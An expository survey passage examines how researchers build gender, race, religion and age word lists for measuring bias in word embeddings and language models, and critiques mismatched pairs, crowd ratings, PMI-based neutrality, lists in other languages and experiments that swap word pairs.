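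The same list contains some poor pairs because its compilers tried to find a partner for every word. It matches "menopause" with "andropause", a word that few people use, and "dowry" with "brideprice". A dowry is property that a bride brings to a marriage, and a bride price is a payment from the groom's side to the bride's family, so neither word refers to a man or a woman. Rare partners are also a problem because WEAT requires the words it compares to be similarly frequent, as Ethayarajh and colleagues showed in a 2019 study that Antoniak and Mimno cite.

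### Lists for race and religion

Race is harder still, because English has no racial equivalent of "he" and "she". Meade and colleagues use six triplets:

| First column | Second column | Third column | Words for |
|---|---|---|---|
| black | caucasian | asian | people |
| african | caucasian | asian | people |
| black | white | asian | people |
| africa | america | asia | places |
| africa | america | china | places |
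| africa | europe | asia | places |

The gender and religion lists have a named source, but the race triplets do not. The triplets probably come from a 2019 paper by Manzini and colleagues on racial bias in embeddings. Antoniak and Mimno reprint that paper's Asian and Caucasian lists. The Asian list matches the third column of the triplets word for word, including repetitions, and the Caucasian list matches the second column in the same way.

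The row (africa, america, china) fails the shared-concept condition because Africa is a continent, China is a country, and "America" usually means the United States. Putting "america" in the same column as "white" and "caucasian" also treats Americans as white, although tens of millions of them are Black or Asian. A program that swaps these words could turn "South Africa" into "South China". "Black" and "white" are also colours, so the program could turn "a black car" into "an Asian car".

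The six triplets contain only ten different words. *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models* uses eight of them for race, leaving out "black" and "white", again without giving a source or reason. Omitting them avoids the confusion with colours but also removes two of the most common English words for racial groups.

Xie and Lukasiewicz also copied the six triplets, and had to find a way to swap words among three groups. If a sentence mentions both Africans and Asians, replacing each word at random could turn both into "caucasian". Their procedure therefore moves all the words for one group to the same new group, and never moves two groups to the same one. They found their methods less effective for race and religion than for gender, and suggest that the limits of data augmentation may be responsible. The quality of the lists could be another reason, but their experiments don't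 separate the two explanations.

To cover more than two or three groups, Saravanan and colleagues compiled 10 tuples for five racial groups and 32 for seven religions. They also compiled 158 gender pairs, keeping gender to two columns because, they said, language datasets contain little data on other genders. Their sources were earlier research, Wikipedia's pages on race and major religious groups, and the website of a sociology course.

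Their race tuples show how difficult it is to fill every column:

| African-American | Anglo-American | Hispanic | Asian | Native-American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negro | Caucasian | Hispanic | Brown | Native-American |
| Black | White | Latino | Brown | light-brown |
| dark-skin | light-skin | white-latino | gray-skin | reddish-brown |
| African | American | Hispanic | Asian | Native-American |

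"Brown" can refer to Asians, but Americans often use it for Latinos too. "Gray-skin" isn't an established term for any racial group. "Negro" is dated and often offensive, while the other words in its row are mostly ordinary, so the words differ in how respectful they are as well as in which race they name. In the nine rows that Saravanan and colleagues print, the last column contains only three different terms, and six of its cells are "Native-American".

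The religion tuples work better where the concept is clear. Quran, Bible, Torah, Gita, Tripitaka, Analects and Tao-Te-Ching are all names of scriptures, although their standing differs between traditions. Other rows break the condition on grammatical form. One contains "islamic", "Christian" and "Jewish" alongside "Hinduism", "Confucius" and "Dao", so it mixes adjectives with a religion, a person and a philosophical concept. Another groups Mohammed and Jesus with Malachi, a minor Hebrew prophet, and Ramakrishna, a nineteenth-century Hindu mystic.

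These mismatches enter the training data. Saravanan and colleagues take sentences from the discussion site Reddit and replace the word for a group with other words from the same tuple. A sentence that fits "Christian" often won't fit "Hinduism", so the resulting sentences may differ in grammar as well as religion. The researchers acknowledge that the method depends heavily on the lists and that the lists do not fully represent any of the groups.

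### Lists published in 2026

Some recent papers describe their lists more fully but still don't explain each word. Marin-Llobet and colleagues, for example, publish three gender lexicons with their 2026 study of images, which looks for the nearest gendered words. The main lexicon has 21 female and 21 male terms. They state that the two sides are equal in size, which matters for their score because a longer list would supply more neighbours by chance.

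Most of the main lexicon can be arranged in pairs, including the problematic actor–actress, but "pregnant" has no male partner. The male list has separate entries for "him" and "his", while the female list has "her" only once, so adding "pregnant" makes the lists equal in length, whether or not that was intended. "Pregnant" also differs in kind from "mother" or "she" because it describes a condition that most women are not in at any given time.

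The other two lexicons are for checking that the results don't depend on the choice of words. One has 28 terms per side, all pronouns or nouns for people, and every term has a partner. It includes "hers", which removes the imbalance among the pronouns. The other has about a hundred first names for each gender. In lower case, "rose", "grace" and "amber" on the female side and "mark" and "christian" on the male side are also ordinary English words.

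The supplement to *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* describes how the researchers chose words for people, women and men. Coders rated the candidate words, and their ratings agreed moderately well. No word scored below the midpoint of the scale, so the researchers kept them all. They then added three words that at least two coders had suggested independently, including "femme" for women. Finally, they added seven gendered words whose counterparts were already on the list, such as "schoolgirls" to match "schoolboys".

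## How people judge which words are gendered by definition

Few of the lists in Antoniak and Mimno's survey came from crowd workers, although asking people is an obvious way to find out which words they regard as gendered. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They accepted only workers in the United States, to keep the answers fairly uniform.

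The questionnaire asked for ten or more words in each of four categories, and gave examples for each:

| | By definition | By stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Male | dude, menswear, king, penis | football, janitor, cocky |
| Female | queen, Jane, girl | pink, sewing, caring, sassy, nurse |

The researchers took the 50 male and 50 female words that workers most often suggested as gendered by definition. They did the same for stereotypes, which gave them two sets of 100 words.

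The questionnaire didn't explain what "by definition" means, so workers had to infer it from the examples. "Menswear" is an odd example, because Bolukbasi and colleagues classed clothing as neutral when they made their own list of gender-specific words. A worker who followed that example could reasonably have added "tuxedo".

### Ten pairs and two kinds of words

The two sets were used to test the ten word pairs that define the gender direction. For the pair she–he, a program labelled a word female if its vector was closer to "she" than to "he", and male otherwise. The label was correct if it matched the workers' category for the word. Guessing would get about half the labels right.

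| Pair | Correct for definitional words | Correct for stereotypical words |
|---|---|---|
| she–he | 92% | 89% |
| her–his | 84% | 87% |
| woman–man | 90% | 83% |
| Mary–John | 75% | 87% |
| herself–himself | 93% | 89% |
| daughter–son | 93% | 91% |
| mother–father | 91% | 85% |
| gal–guy | 85% | 85% |
| girl–boy | 90% | 86% |
| female–male | 84% | 75% |

Bolukbasi and colleagues concluded that the pairs capture the intuitive notion of gender. That seems right, but the pairs are about equally accurate on both kinds of words, averaging 87.7 per cent for definitional words and 85.7 per cent for stereotypical ones across the ten pairs. The gap for she–he is three words in a hundred, which could easily be chance, and Mary–John and her–his were more accurate on the stereotypical words.

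Closeness to a pair therefore shows which gender a word is associated with, but not why, as with "brother" and "nurse". A list of female words compiled from the nearest neighbours of "she" would include stereotypical words such as "sewing" along with definitional ones such as "waitress".

A word that is gendered by definition can even fall on the wrong side of the gender direction. Both "female" and "male" fall on the female side, although "female" lies further out. Bolukbasi and colleagues guess that phrases such as "male nurse" are the reason.

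Ten crowd workers also rated each occupation word as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the words' positions between "she" and "he" in a word embedding. The correlation between two embeddings made from different texts with different programs was much higher, at 0.81. The embeddings evidently share some gender associations that these workers did not report, or reported differently.

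In another task, ten workers looked at each of 150 word pairs that a program had proposed as analogies to she–he. They answered two separate questions: whether the analogy made sense, and whether it reflected a gender stereotype. At least half of the workers found 72 of the pairs appropriate, and at least half found 29 of them stereotypical. Some answers were nearly unanimous and others were split:

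| Pair | Workers who found it appropriate | Workers who found it stereotypical |
|---|---|---|
| queens–kings | 10 | 1 |
| nurse–surgeon | 1 | 9 |
| hairdresser–barber | 6 | 5 |
| soprano–baritone | 4 | 5 |
| handbag–briefcase | 8 | 3 |

The votes for hairdresser–barber add up to 11, so at least one worker thought the pair was both appropriate and stereotypical. Eight workers accepted handbag–briefcase, although the definition of a briefcase doesn't require a male owner. People seem to accept an analogy when it is familiar, so such votes are a weak test of whether a word is gendered by definition.

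### A classifier trained on 218 words

To separate gender-specific words from the rest, Bolukbasi and colleagues needed something other than distance to a pair. They had their hand-made list of 218 words from a vocabulary of 26,377 frequent words and phrases, and they treated the other 26,159 as neutral. They used these labels to train a linear support vector machine, a standard program for sorting items into two classes. It computes a score for each word from the 300 coordinates of its vector:

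score(w) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a₃₀₀w₃₀₀ + b

A word with a positive score is classified as gender-specific. Training finds the weights a₁ to a₃₀₀ and the constant b that leave the widest gap between the two classes, with a penalty for words on the wrong side.

The classifier should give positive scores to both "king" and "queen" and negative scores to both "football" and "sewing". The line from "she" to "he" can't do this, because it puts "queen" with "sewing" and "king" with "football". The classifier can find a different direction in the same space because it learns from examples of both classes.

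Bolukbasi and colleagues then applied the classifier to the rest of the embedding, which has 3 million words and phrases. It labelled another 6,231 as gender-specific, for a total of 6,449.

They estimated the classifier's accuracy by repeatedly training it on nine tenths of the labelled words and testing it on the remaining tenth. It was right well over 99 per cent of the time, but a program that called every word neutral would also be right over 99 per cent of the time, because fewer than 1 per cent of the words are gender-specific. When the researchers gave the two classes equal weight, the accuracy was 95.1 per cent.

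A classifier that got 95 per cent of each class right would find 207 of the 218 gender-specific words, but it would also mislabel about 1,300 neutral ones, because there are far more neutral words. The F-score accounts for this by combining precision, the share of words labelled gender-specific that really are, with recall, the share of gender-specific words that the classifier finds. The actual classifier's F-score was 0.627 out of a possible 1. If its precision and recall were equal, it would miss more than a third of the gender-specific words, and more than a third of the words it labelled gender-specific would be neutral. The 6,231 words it added therefore probably include many mistakes, and may include more than this estimate implies, since rare words have less reliable vectors.

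All these figures measure agreement with the list of 218 words, which has faults. It includes "deer", "feminism", "obstetrics" and "barbershop". "Deer" is probably on the list because WordNet's definition mentions the male's antlers and the researchers missed it when they reviewed the results by hand. They also name three words that usually go with one gender but have exceptions: "beard" (some women have one), "estrogen" (men have small amounts) and "rabbi" (some congregations have female rabbis). Their rule was to treat doubtful words as neutral, but "beard" and "estrogen" are on the list and "rabbi" isn't.

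### Criteria for a single word

Görge and colleagues set out more explicit rules in December 2025. They wanted to count how often a text mentions each group, and to do so for age and religion as well as gender. A word on one of their lists should meet six criteria:

- It is a category label, meaning that people use it to refer to a group or to a member of the group. This rules out animal pairs such as cow–bull.
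- It is linguistically correct, which includes spelling.
- It is unambiguous, so it belongs to only one of the groups.
- It is free of association. "Nurse" does not belong on a female list, nor "peaceful" on a Buddhist one.
- It is simple. If "male developer" were on the list as well as "male", a program would count the same mention twice.
- It is not a proper name. "Jordan" can be a man or a woman, and a man called Markus need not be a Christian.

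Three further criteria, all optional, concern whether a list is complete. It should include counterparts, have both singular and plural forms, and be long enough that adding more words no longer changes the measurement.

They tested this last criterion on Small Heap, a 50-million-token collection of web pages, news and Wikipedia articles. Their score adds up how far each gender's share of the mentions is from an equal share, then halves the total. It ranges from 0 for perfect balance to 0.5 when only one gender appears. Small Heap has 592,243 mentions of male words and 235,461 of female words, or 71.6 and 28.4 per cent. Each share is 21.6 percentage points from 50, so the score is 0.216. Once the lists contained the 30 most frequent words, adding another changed the score by less than 0.00001, so a few common words such as "he" and "she" determine the result of simple counting.

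### Words proposed by a language model

Görge and colleagues used two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama 3.3, to generate the words. They prompted the models for at least 300 words per group, giving them rules based on the criteria, with good and bad examples. They ran the prompt 15 times for each gender and merged the results.

For comparison, the team used the 222 pairs from *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*. One member checked these pairs against the six criteria and kept 171. GPT-4.1 proposed more words than Llama 3.3, including more of the words on the checked list, so the team continued with GPT-4.1 alone.

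| Source | Female words | Male words | Share of the 171 female words found | Share of the 171 male words found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 589 | 426 | 53% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,154 | 1,358 | 80% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 after human checking | 142 | 142 | 56% | 56% |

The team then counted how often each of GPT-4.1's words occurs in Small Heap. They took the 300 pairs with the most frequent male words and the 300 with the most frequent female words, and removed the duplicates, which left 324 pairs. Human checkers kept 142 of these. They rejected 56 per cent of the model's pairs, compared with 23 per cent of the published ones.

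Görge and colleagues give an example of a rejected word for each group, including these:

| List | Rejected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Male | manager | ambiguous |
| Female | manageress | archaic |
| Young | learner | association |
| Middle-aged | parent | ambiguous |
| Old | respected | association |
| Buddhist | monk | ambiguous |
| Christian | European | association |

Middle age was the hardest group to find words for. The model suggested "parent", but a parent can be 20 or 80, and most of its other suggestions also fitted people of various ages. That left only 19 words for middle age, compared with 83 for the young and 81 for the old.

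The prompt may have caused some of the rejections. It included "monk" as a good example for Buddhists, which the human checker then had to remove. It also included "Laura" as an example of a category label, a few lines before an instruction to avoid names such as Laura. A clearer prompt might have led to fewer rejections, so the 56 per cent shouldn't be read as a general error rate for lists from language models.

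### What the human check missed

A single team member did each check, so there is no way to calculate how often two people would have agreed. Judging by the printed lists, they might have disagreed fairly often. Görge and colleagues acknowledge that linguists should have had more input.

The checked version of the published list still has the simple misspellings "mentleman" and "adultor", despite the criterion on spelling. The Hindu list still has "chaturvedi", although the paper gives it as an example of a name that the check removed. It also has two similar surnames, "dwivedi" and "trivedi".

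Other decisions are hard to reconcile. "Manager" is excluded because it also fits women, but "actor" is on both gender lists. The list for old people excludes "respected" because it is only associated with age, but keeps "venerable", "wrinkled" and "curmudgeon". "Primaries" is on the list for the young, presumably as a word for primary-school pupils, although in American news it usually refers to elections.

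The check improved the published list by removing bachelor–spinster, dowry–brideprice and menopause–andropause, but it left in bloke–wench, dude–chick, tailor–seamstress and governor–governess. Bloke–wench survived because the six criteria apply to one word at a time. "Bloke" refers only to men and "wench" only to women, so both pass, even though "bloke" is friendly modern slang and "wench" is old-fashioned and demeaning. The recommendation to include counterparts doesn't help, because it doesn't specify what a counterpart has to share with its partner. Tailor–seamstress is a different kind of mistake. Women can be tailors, so "tailor" should have failed the test of ambiguity on its own.

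The list from GPT-4.1 contains none of these four pairs, and it includes sir–dame, which is missing from the widely copied list of 57 pairs. But it also pairs "sir" with "mam", "madam" and "ma'am", and "pageboy" with "maid". It lists bride–groom in both orders, so a program that expects the male word first would put "bride" in both columns.

Such mistakes have almost no effect on Görge and colleagues' counts, which depend on the most common words. Swapping words in sentences is harder to get right. Their basic method replaces a word with a randomly chosen one from the other group's list that has the same part of speech, so it ignores the pairs. One person judged 100 of its results for each type of group and found that it made the right decision in 40 per cent of cases for gender, 23 per cent for age and 6 per cent for religion. In a second version, a language model chose most of the replacements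 and checked the finished sentences, and the program could leave a sentence unchanged. The figures rose to 77 per cent for gender, 78 per cent for age and 46 per cent for religion. Models that the team trained on the corrected text did not consistently score better on tests of bias, and sometimes did no better than the same models trained on untreated text.

### Ratings on a scale

A list forces a yes or no for every word. Psychologists who study how people process words usually ask for a rating instead, and several teams have now collected gender ratings for thousands of words. The Glasgow Norms of Scott and colleagues, with about 33 raters per word, cover English. Two newer sets cover other languages:

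- Vankrunkelsven, Yang and colleagues (2024) collected ratings for 24,037 Dutch words on a five-point scale, from ten men and ten women per word.
- Preininger, Brand and colleagues (2025), in *SocioLex-CZ*, had 1,254 young adults rate 2,999 Czech words from very masculine to very feminine, which works out at about 40 raters per word.

The average ratings are stable. Vankrunkelsven and colleagues report that their ratings are highly reliable and correlate well with English ratings. Preininger and colleagues also report good reliability, and the Glasgow Norms closely match an earlier English study.

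A word's average rating can be stable even when individual raters disagree. Suppose the ratings of a word have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so that answers of 3, 4 and 5 are all common. The average of 33 such ratings would still typically be within about 0.2 points of the population average. Two studies can therefore produce nearly the same ranking of words even if the raters within each study disagree considerably.

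*The Interaction of Morphological and Stereotypical Gender Information in Russian* reports how much people agree about individual words. Participants rated 160 Russian nouns for people by the proportions of men and women they refer to. The ratings varied least for nouns at the two ends of the scale and in the middle, and more for those in between. Earlier work on English, German and French had found the same pattern.

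Some agreement about words rated near the ends of the scale is inevitable, because an average can be close to the maximum or minimum only if nearly everyone chooses a number near it. Agreement about words in the middle is more informative, because a middle average could also come from half the raters choosing one end and half the other. People largely agree that certain nouns apply equally to men and women, but they disagree about nouns that lean moderately towards one gender, which are the words for which a list-maker most needs guidance.

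It is harder to tell whether the ratings form separate clusters or a continuum. In the Glasgow Norms, the words' average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.91. If they roughly follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the words lie between 3.2 and 5.0, close to the midpoint of 4. This looks more like a continuum with few words at the ends than like two large groups. But about a hundred words such as "father" and "queen" could form tight clusters at the ends without much effect on the standard deviation of all 5,553 words. Scott and colleagues did not test for clusters. Jankowiak and colleagues chose their nouns in advance to be feminine, masculine or neutral, so we can't tell from their ratings either.

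The choice of raters may also affect the results. In Jankowiak and colleagues' study, women responded more strongly to gender stereotypes than men. So did people whose descriptions of their own character matched what society expects of their gender. Women made up 72 per cent of the raters for the Glasgow Norms and about 75 per cent for the Czech words, and most of the raters in both studies were young. In the Dutch study, equal numbers of men and women rated each word.

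In the Glasgow Norms, words with more positive meanings also tended to be rated as more feminine, with a rank correlation of 0.42. A female list made from the most feminine words would therefore probably contain more pleasant words than the matching male list, and a difference between the lists on a bias test could reflect pleasantness rather than gender.

The Glasgow Norms have the advantage of treating the senses of a word separately. For 379 ambiguous words, some people rated the word alone and others rated it with a note on its meaning, such as "pen (ink)" or "pen (cage)". Rating "colt" this way would separate the young horse from the pistol.

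But even perfect agreement among raters would not identify the words that are gendered by definition, because these scales measure how strongly people associate a word with a gender. For example, Preininger and colleagues began every list with the Czech word for "necklace" so that participants could get used to the scale. They chose it because a pilot study indicated that people reliably place it towards one end, even though its definition doesn't specify a gender.

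## How attribute and neutral words behave in real text

People in rating studies mostly judge words on their own, but words in real text appear in sentences. Writers often use male words without referring to any man, and some words for people in general appear in much the same contexts as words for men.

### Male words that don't refer to men

Bolukbasi and colleagues illustrate how messy usage is with "man", which can be an exclamation ("oh man!"), a verb ("man the station") or a word for people of either gender. When they needed a single pair for ranking occupations, they chose she–he over woman–man because the pronouns are frequent and have fewer other senses.

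"Grandfather", unlike "grandmother", is also a verb. To grandfather a contract is to let it continue under the old rules after the rules change. "Guys" means men in "two guys robbed the bank", but in "are you guys ready?" it usually means everyone present.

A program that counts male words will count "man the station" as a mention of a man, and one that swaps words will turn "man is mortal" into "woman is mortal", which is no longer about everyone. Bolukbasi and colleagues' debiasing method includes a step that makes every neutral word equally close to both members of a pair. They warn that this removes a useful distinction, because a language model should assign a higher probability to "grandfather a regulation" than to "grandmother a regulation". They offer a milder version with a setting that controls how much of the original difference remains.

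Readers work out a word's sense from the words nearby, and a program can do some of this. A part-of-speech tagger can recognise the verb in "man the station", but it can't separate "the man has landed" from "man has landed on the moon", because "man" is a noun in both and the only clue is the missing article. "Guys" is harder still, because "the guys in accounting" may or may not include women, and the rest of the sentence may not show which. A list of bare words contains none of these clues and gives each spelling a single gender.

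Contextual models help separate a word's senses, but perhaps not enough. *Is She Even Relevant?* (Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove, 2026), a study of Dutch, explains that a model such as BERT starts from the same vector for every sense of a word and separates the senses only in its deeper layers. Even if a tagger picks out the right occurrences, their vectors may vary in ways unrelated to gender. The researchers therefore left out *zij* ("she" or "they") and *haar* ("her" or "hair").

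### Words for people that lean male

"Person", "someone" and "humanity" have neutral dictionary definitions. In *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022) examined how people use such words. They used existing static embeddings, computed with the program fastText from a 2017 collection of over 630 billion words of web text. For each of 30 words for people, they calculated the average cosine similarity with 36 words for men and with 38 words for women.

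The average was 0.16 for the male words and 0.14 for the female ones. This gap is just under half a standard deviation, a medium effect by the usual conventions. The gap was larger with GloVe embeddings (0.19 against 0.15), and it also appeared in embeddings made from biomedical research text and clinical notes.

English speakers sometimes use "he" and "man" for people of unknown gender, which could have produced the gap. The study's supplement reports a check that left out "he", "man", five related forms and their female counterparts. The gap shrank only from 0.47 to 0.43 standard deviations. The check kept "guys" and "men" on the male list, but removing the words one at a time also made little difference.

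The team also compared the gendered words with 538 adjectives for personality traits. These too were closer to the male words, by 0.29 standard deviations. For 145 of the traits, three raters agreed on which gender the stereotype concerned:

| | Traits stereotypical of men | Traits stereotypical of women |
|---|---|---|
| Words for men | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Words for women | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Words for men were about equally close to male and female traits, while words for women were closer to female traits. WEAT would not show this asymmetry, because it measures only the difference between two differences. The result here is (0.14 − 0.13) − (0.14 − 0.14) = 0.01, and it would be the same if only the words for men followed the stereotype. The evidence for the asymmetry is fairly weak for traits (p = 0.039, and 0.049 with a second set of traits) but stronger for verbs.

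Bailey and colleagues call their main result "a fundamental bias in our species' collective view of itself". That claim is too broad for a study of English text by mostly unknown writers. Similar contexts also don't prove that readers picture a man when they see "person". The lists contain no words for non-binary people, so the study can't show how close those words are to "people".

The result means that "person" is a poor neutral point for a word list. It leans slightly male, so a researcher who treats it as the midpoint between male and female would underestimate how far other words lean male.

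### Defining neutrality by counting

Another approach is to call a word neutral if it appears equally often with male and female words, after allowing for how common those words are. The usual measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, g) = log [ P(w, g) / (P(w) × P(g)) ]

P(w) is the share of windows (short stretches of text) that contain the word w, and P(w, g) is the share that contain both w and the gendered word g. A PMI of zero means the two words appear together as often as they would by chance.

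In an invented collection of one million windows, "she" appears in 20,000 and "he" in 40,000. "Nurse" appears in 500, so we would expect it to appear with "she" in 10 windows and with "he" in 20 by chance. If the actual counts are 40 and 20, the PMI of "nurse" is log(40/10) = 1.39 with "she" and log(20/20) = 0 with "he", using natural logarithms. The score is the first PMI minus the second, or 1.39, which means "nurse" is more strongly associated with "she" than with "he".

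| Word | Windows | With "she" | With "he" | PMI with "she" | PMI with "he" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 500 | 40 | 20 | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| work | 1,000 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| garden | 1,000 | 40 | 40 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

"Work" appears with "he" twice as often as with "she", but it is neutral because "he" is twice as common overall. "Garden" appears equally often with both pronouns, so it leans female.

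Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*, calculated this score from the Pile, a large public collection of training text, using windows of ten words. About 21,700 words, including "time", "good" and "work", had scores in a narrow band around zero, and the researchers drew 500 of them at random. Even within this band, "dormitory" leaned slightly female and "decision" slightly male.

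ChatGPT wrote sentences using the 500 words, and the researchers paired each sentence with a version for the other gender, such as "We appreciate that he's here" and "We appreciate that she's here". They also filtered the pairs by their most gendered word. In the strictest test, no word could score above 0.65 or below −0.65.

A model passed the test for a pair if it gave neither version more than 1.65 times the probability of the other. The 28 models, all from 2024 or earlier, passed the test for only 9 to 41 per cent of the shortest sentences. Tightening the limit on gendered words changed these figures by less than 1.4 percentage points. Belem and colleagues conclude that gendered words in a sentence are not the only source of bias.

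Part of the result may come from the definition of a pass. PMI corrects for how common each pronoun is, but the comparison of probabilities doesn't. In the invented example, a model that reproduced the text exactly would give "he" twice the probability of "she" near "work", so it would fail on a word that is neutral by PMI. This can't explain all the failures, because some models gave the female version the higher probability more often. For MPT 30B, female-leaning pairs outnumbered male-leaning ones by 58 percentage points, while for Mixtral male-leaning pairs were ahead by 52 points.

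### Why counting still needs a word list

The method is circular because someone has to choose the gendered words before the counting starts. Belem and colleagues chose "he" and "she", so "neutral" in their study means neutral with respect to those two pronouns. If they had used "man" and "woman" instead, "station" might lean male because "man" is also a verb, as in "man a station". The scores also depend on the text, so a word that is neutral in the Pile may not be neutral in a collection of novels.

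Counting, like measuring closeness to a word pair, doesn't separate words gendered by stereotype from words gendered by definition, so it would remove both "nurse" and "queen" from the neutral list. That works for Belem and colleagues, who wanted sentences without gender associations, but a test for stereotypes needs "nurse" on the list.

### Lists in other languages

Many bias tests compare two sentences that differ only in gender, and this design depends on English grammar. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025), in *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, reviewed 106 papers on bias in other languages and in multilingual models. They describe a case in which the test failed in Finnish, which has one pronoun, *hän*, for both "he" and "she". "He was timid" and "She was timid" both become *Hän oli arka*, so there is nothing to compare. Researchers have replaced the pronouns with names or with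 words such as "man" and "woman", or dropped the sentences.

In French, "Women talk a lot" and "Men talk a lot" can become *Les femmes sont bavardes* and *Les hommes sont bavards*, where the adjective changes along with the noun. Half the words differ, so a difference in probability may have little to do with the stereotype. The French team rephrased the sentences with a verb that stays the same for both genders.

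German marks gender on nouns that English leaves unmarked. The usual translation of "the person", *die Person*, is grammatically feminine, and *der Mensch* ("the human being") is masculine, although either can refer to anyone. In *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues (2025) tested whether this matters. They asked eight models, about 2,000 times each, to describe a fictional person. Each prompt contained one of these nouns and no stereotype.

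The rate at which the character's gender matched the noun's grammatical gender ranged from 53 per cent of texts for Claude 3 Haiku to 80 per cent for GPT-4o mini. Claude 3 Haiku described women 93 per cent of the time, which left little room for grammar to have an effect. The study used only six prompts, so other differences in their wording may have contributed. Still, a researcher who translates "person" into German has to choose a noun, and that choice may affect the result.

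Most German occupation words in the male column are ambiguous because they can also refer to women. *Lehrer* can mean a male teacher or any teacher, while *Lehrerin* means only a female teacher. The English pair *actor*–*actress* has the same fault.

### Dutch profession nouns

Dutch is between German and English. *Leraar* ("teacher") was historically masculine, but people now use it for teachers of any gender, alongside the explicitly female *lerares*. Speakers in the Netherlands increasingly avoid the female forms, while those in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, use them more and find them more acceptable. A list that classes *leraar* as neutral may therefore fit newspapers from the Netherlands better than Flemish ones.

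Klein and colleagues studied how a model handles such nouns by training BERT from scratch on 508 Dutch books, about 26 million words in total. They adapted an English list of gendered pairs, but some pairs merged in translation, such as man–woman and husband–wife, which both became *man–vrouw*. They also left out *zij* and *haar*, which removed he–she, him–her and his–her. They report 60 pairs, but their table of word counts has only 31, including *gozer* ("bloke") paired with *wijf*, an insulting word for a woman.

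They then trained a linear support vector machine, as Bolukbasi and colleagues had, to separate occurrences of the male words from occurrences of the female ones. Its accuracy rose from chance to about 92 per cent by the model's twentieth pass through the text, then levelled off. They used the classifier's weights as a gender direction.

Klein and colleagues tested 5,148 short sentences, such as *De vrouw is een directeur* ("The woman is a director"), to see whether the vector for the profession fell on the side of the subject's gender. It did in 82.5 per cent of sentences that fitted the stereotype and 43.7 per cent of those that went against it. They classed a profession as stereotypically male if women made up less than 50 per cent of its job category in Dutch employment figures, so "artist" counts as male although 41 per cent of the people in its category are women.

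Their detailed results are easier to interpret as the share of profession nouns that fell on the female side:

| Profession noun | Woman as subject | Man as subject |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked, mostly women in the job | 60% | 60% |
| Unmarked, mostly men in the job | 9% | 7% |
| Female ending, mostly women in the job | 97% | not tested |
| Female ending, mostly men in the job | 83% | not tested |

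Whether the sentence was about a man or a woman made almost no difference to unmarked nouns. The job the noun named seems to matter more. *Directeur* and similar nouns nearly always fell on the male side, even when the sentence was about a woman. Klein and colleagues describe this as a male default, which fits only part of the table, because unmarked nouns for jobs held mostly by women fell on the female side more often than not, even when the sentence was about a man.

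These figures count only which side of the dividing line each vector fell on, so the subject may have moved vectors without pushing them across it. The line's position is also uncertain, because the gender score omits the constant that the classifier uses to separate the two classes. The model is very small by current standards, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

The strong effect of female endings may partly reflect the word list. Klein and colleagues caution that their gender direction mixes word endings with social associations. The list used to find it includes *koningin* ("queen"), *hertogin* ("duchess") and *prinses* ("princess"), which have endings similar to those of *kokkin* ("female cook") and *kunstenares* ("female artist"), so the classifier may have learned to recognise the endings. The researchers suggest testing this with invented professions, such as *blorateur*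 and *bloratrice*, which differ in their endings but have no stereotypes.

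## Experiments that change the word list

Klein and colleagues suspected that the word endings in their Dutch list had affected their result. The most direct way to test such a suspicion is to change only the words and keep the model and the measure the same. Several teams have done this, mostly with gender lists and static embeddings.

### Replacing one pair with another

Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) tested word pairs one at a time in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*. They took the ten gender pairs of Bolukbasi and colleagues and 320 occupation words, and scored every occupation with each pair in a word2vec embedding of news text. They used four measures:

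- Direct bias, keeping the sign so that it shows a direction. With one pair, the gender direction is simply the difference between the two words' vectors.
- WEAT's association score for a single word. With one word on each side it equals direct bias, so the two measures share their results.
- The relational inner product association (RIPA), a variant that keeps the length of the word's vector.
- The neighbourhood bias metric, which takes a word's 100 nearest neighbours on a list of supposedly neutral words and subtracts the share that lean male from the share that lean female. A pair still determines which way each neighbour leans.

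The team treated each pair as a judge who labels every occupation male or female, and calculated how well the ten judges agreed. Some agreement would occur by chance, so they used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If half of all labels were male, chance agreement would be 50 per cent. A kappa of 0.45 would then mean that two pairs agree on just under three quarters of the occupations, and a kappa of 0.29 on just under two thirds.

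| Measure | Kappa for direction | Changes of pair that moved a score by at least one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct bias and WEAT score | 0.45 | 69% |
| RIPA | 0.42 | 66% |
| Neighbourhood bias | 0.29 | 71% |

Under RIPA, "surgeon" leaned male when the word pair was she–he and female when it was woman–man. Only about a quarter of the occupations leaned towards the same gender with all ten pairs under direct bias or RIPA, and fewer than 15 per cent did under the neighbourhood metric.

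Kappa counts a tiny shift across zero as a full disagreement, so the last column of the table is a useful check. That column measures shifts against a standard deviation that Zhang and colleagues calculated from the scores of 48,088 frequent words. Two unrelated scores from a bell curve with that standard deviation would differ by at least that much only about 48 per cent of the time, so the scores of occupation words must be more spread out than those of ordinary words. The shifts are therefore large compared with the spread among ordinary words, but less remarkable compared with the spread among occupation words.

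When both used the same word pair, direct bias and RIPA agreed on direction with an average kappa of 0.83, so the choice of pair mattered more than the choice between these two formulas. Capitalization also mattered. Direct bias gave fairly similar directions with she–he and She–He (0.65), but almost unrelated ones with gal–guy and Gal–Guy (0.03), perhaps because "Guy" is also a man's name.

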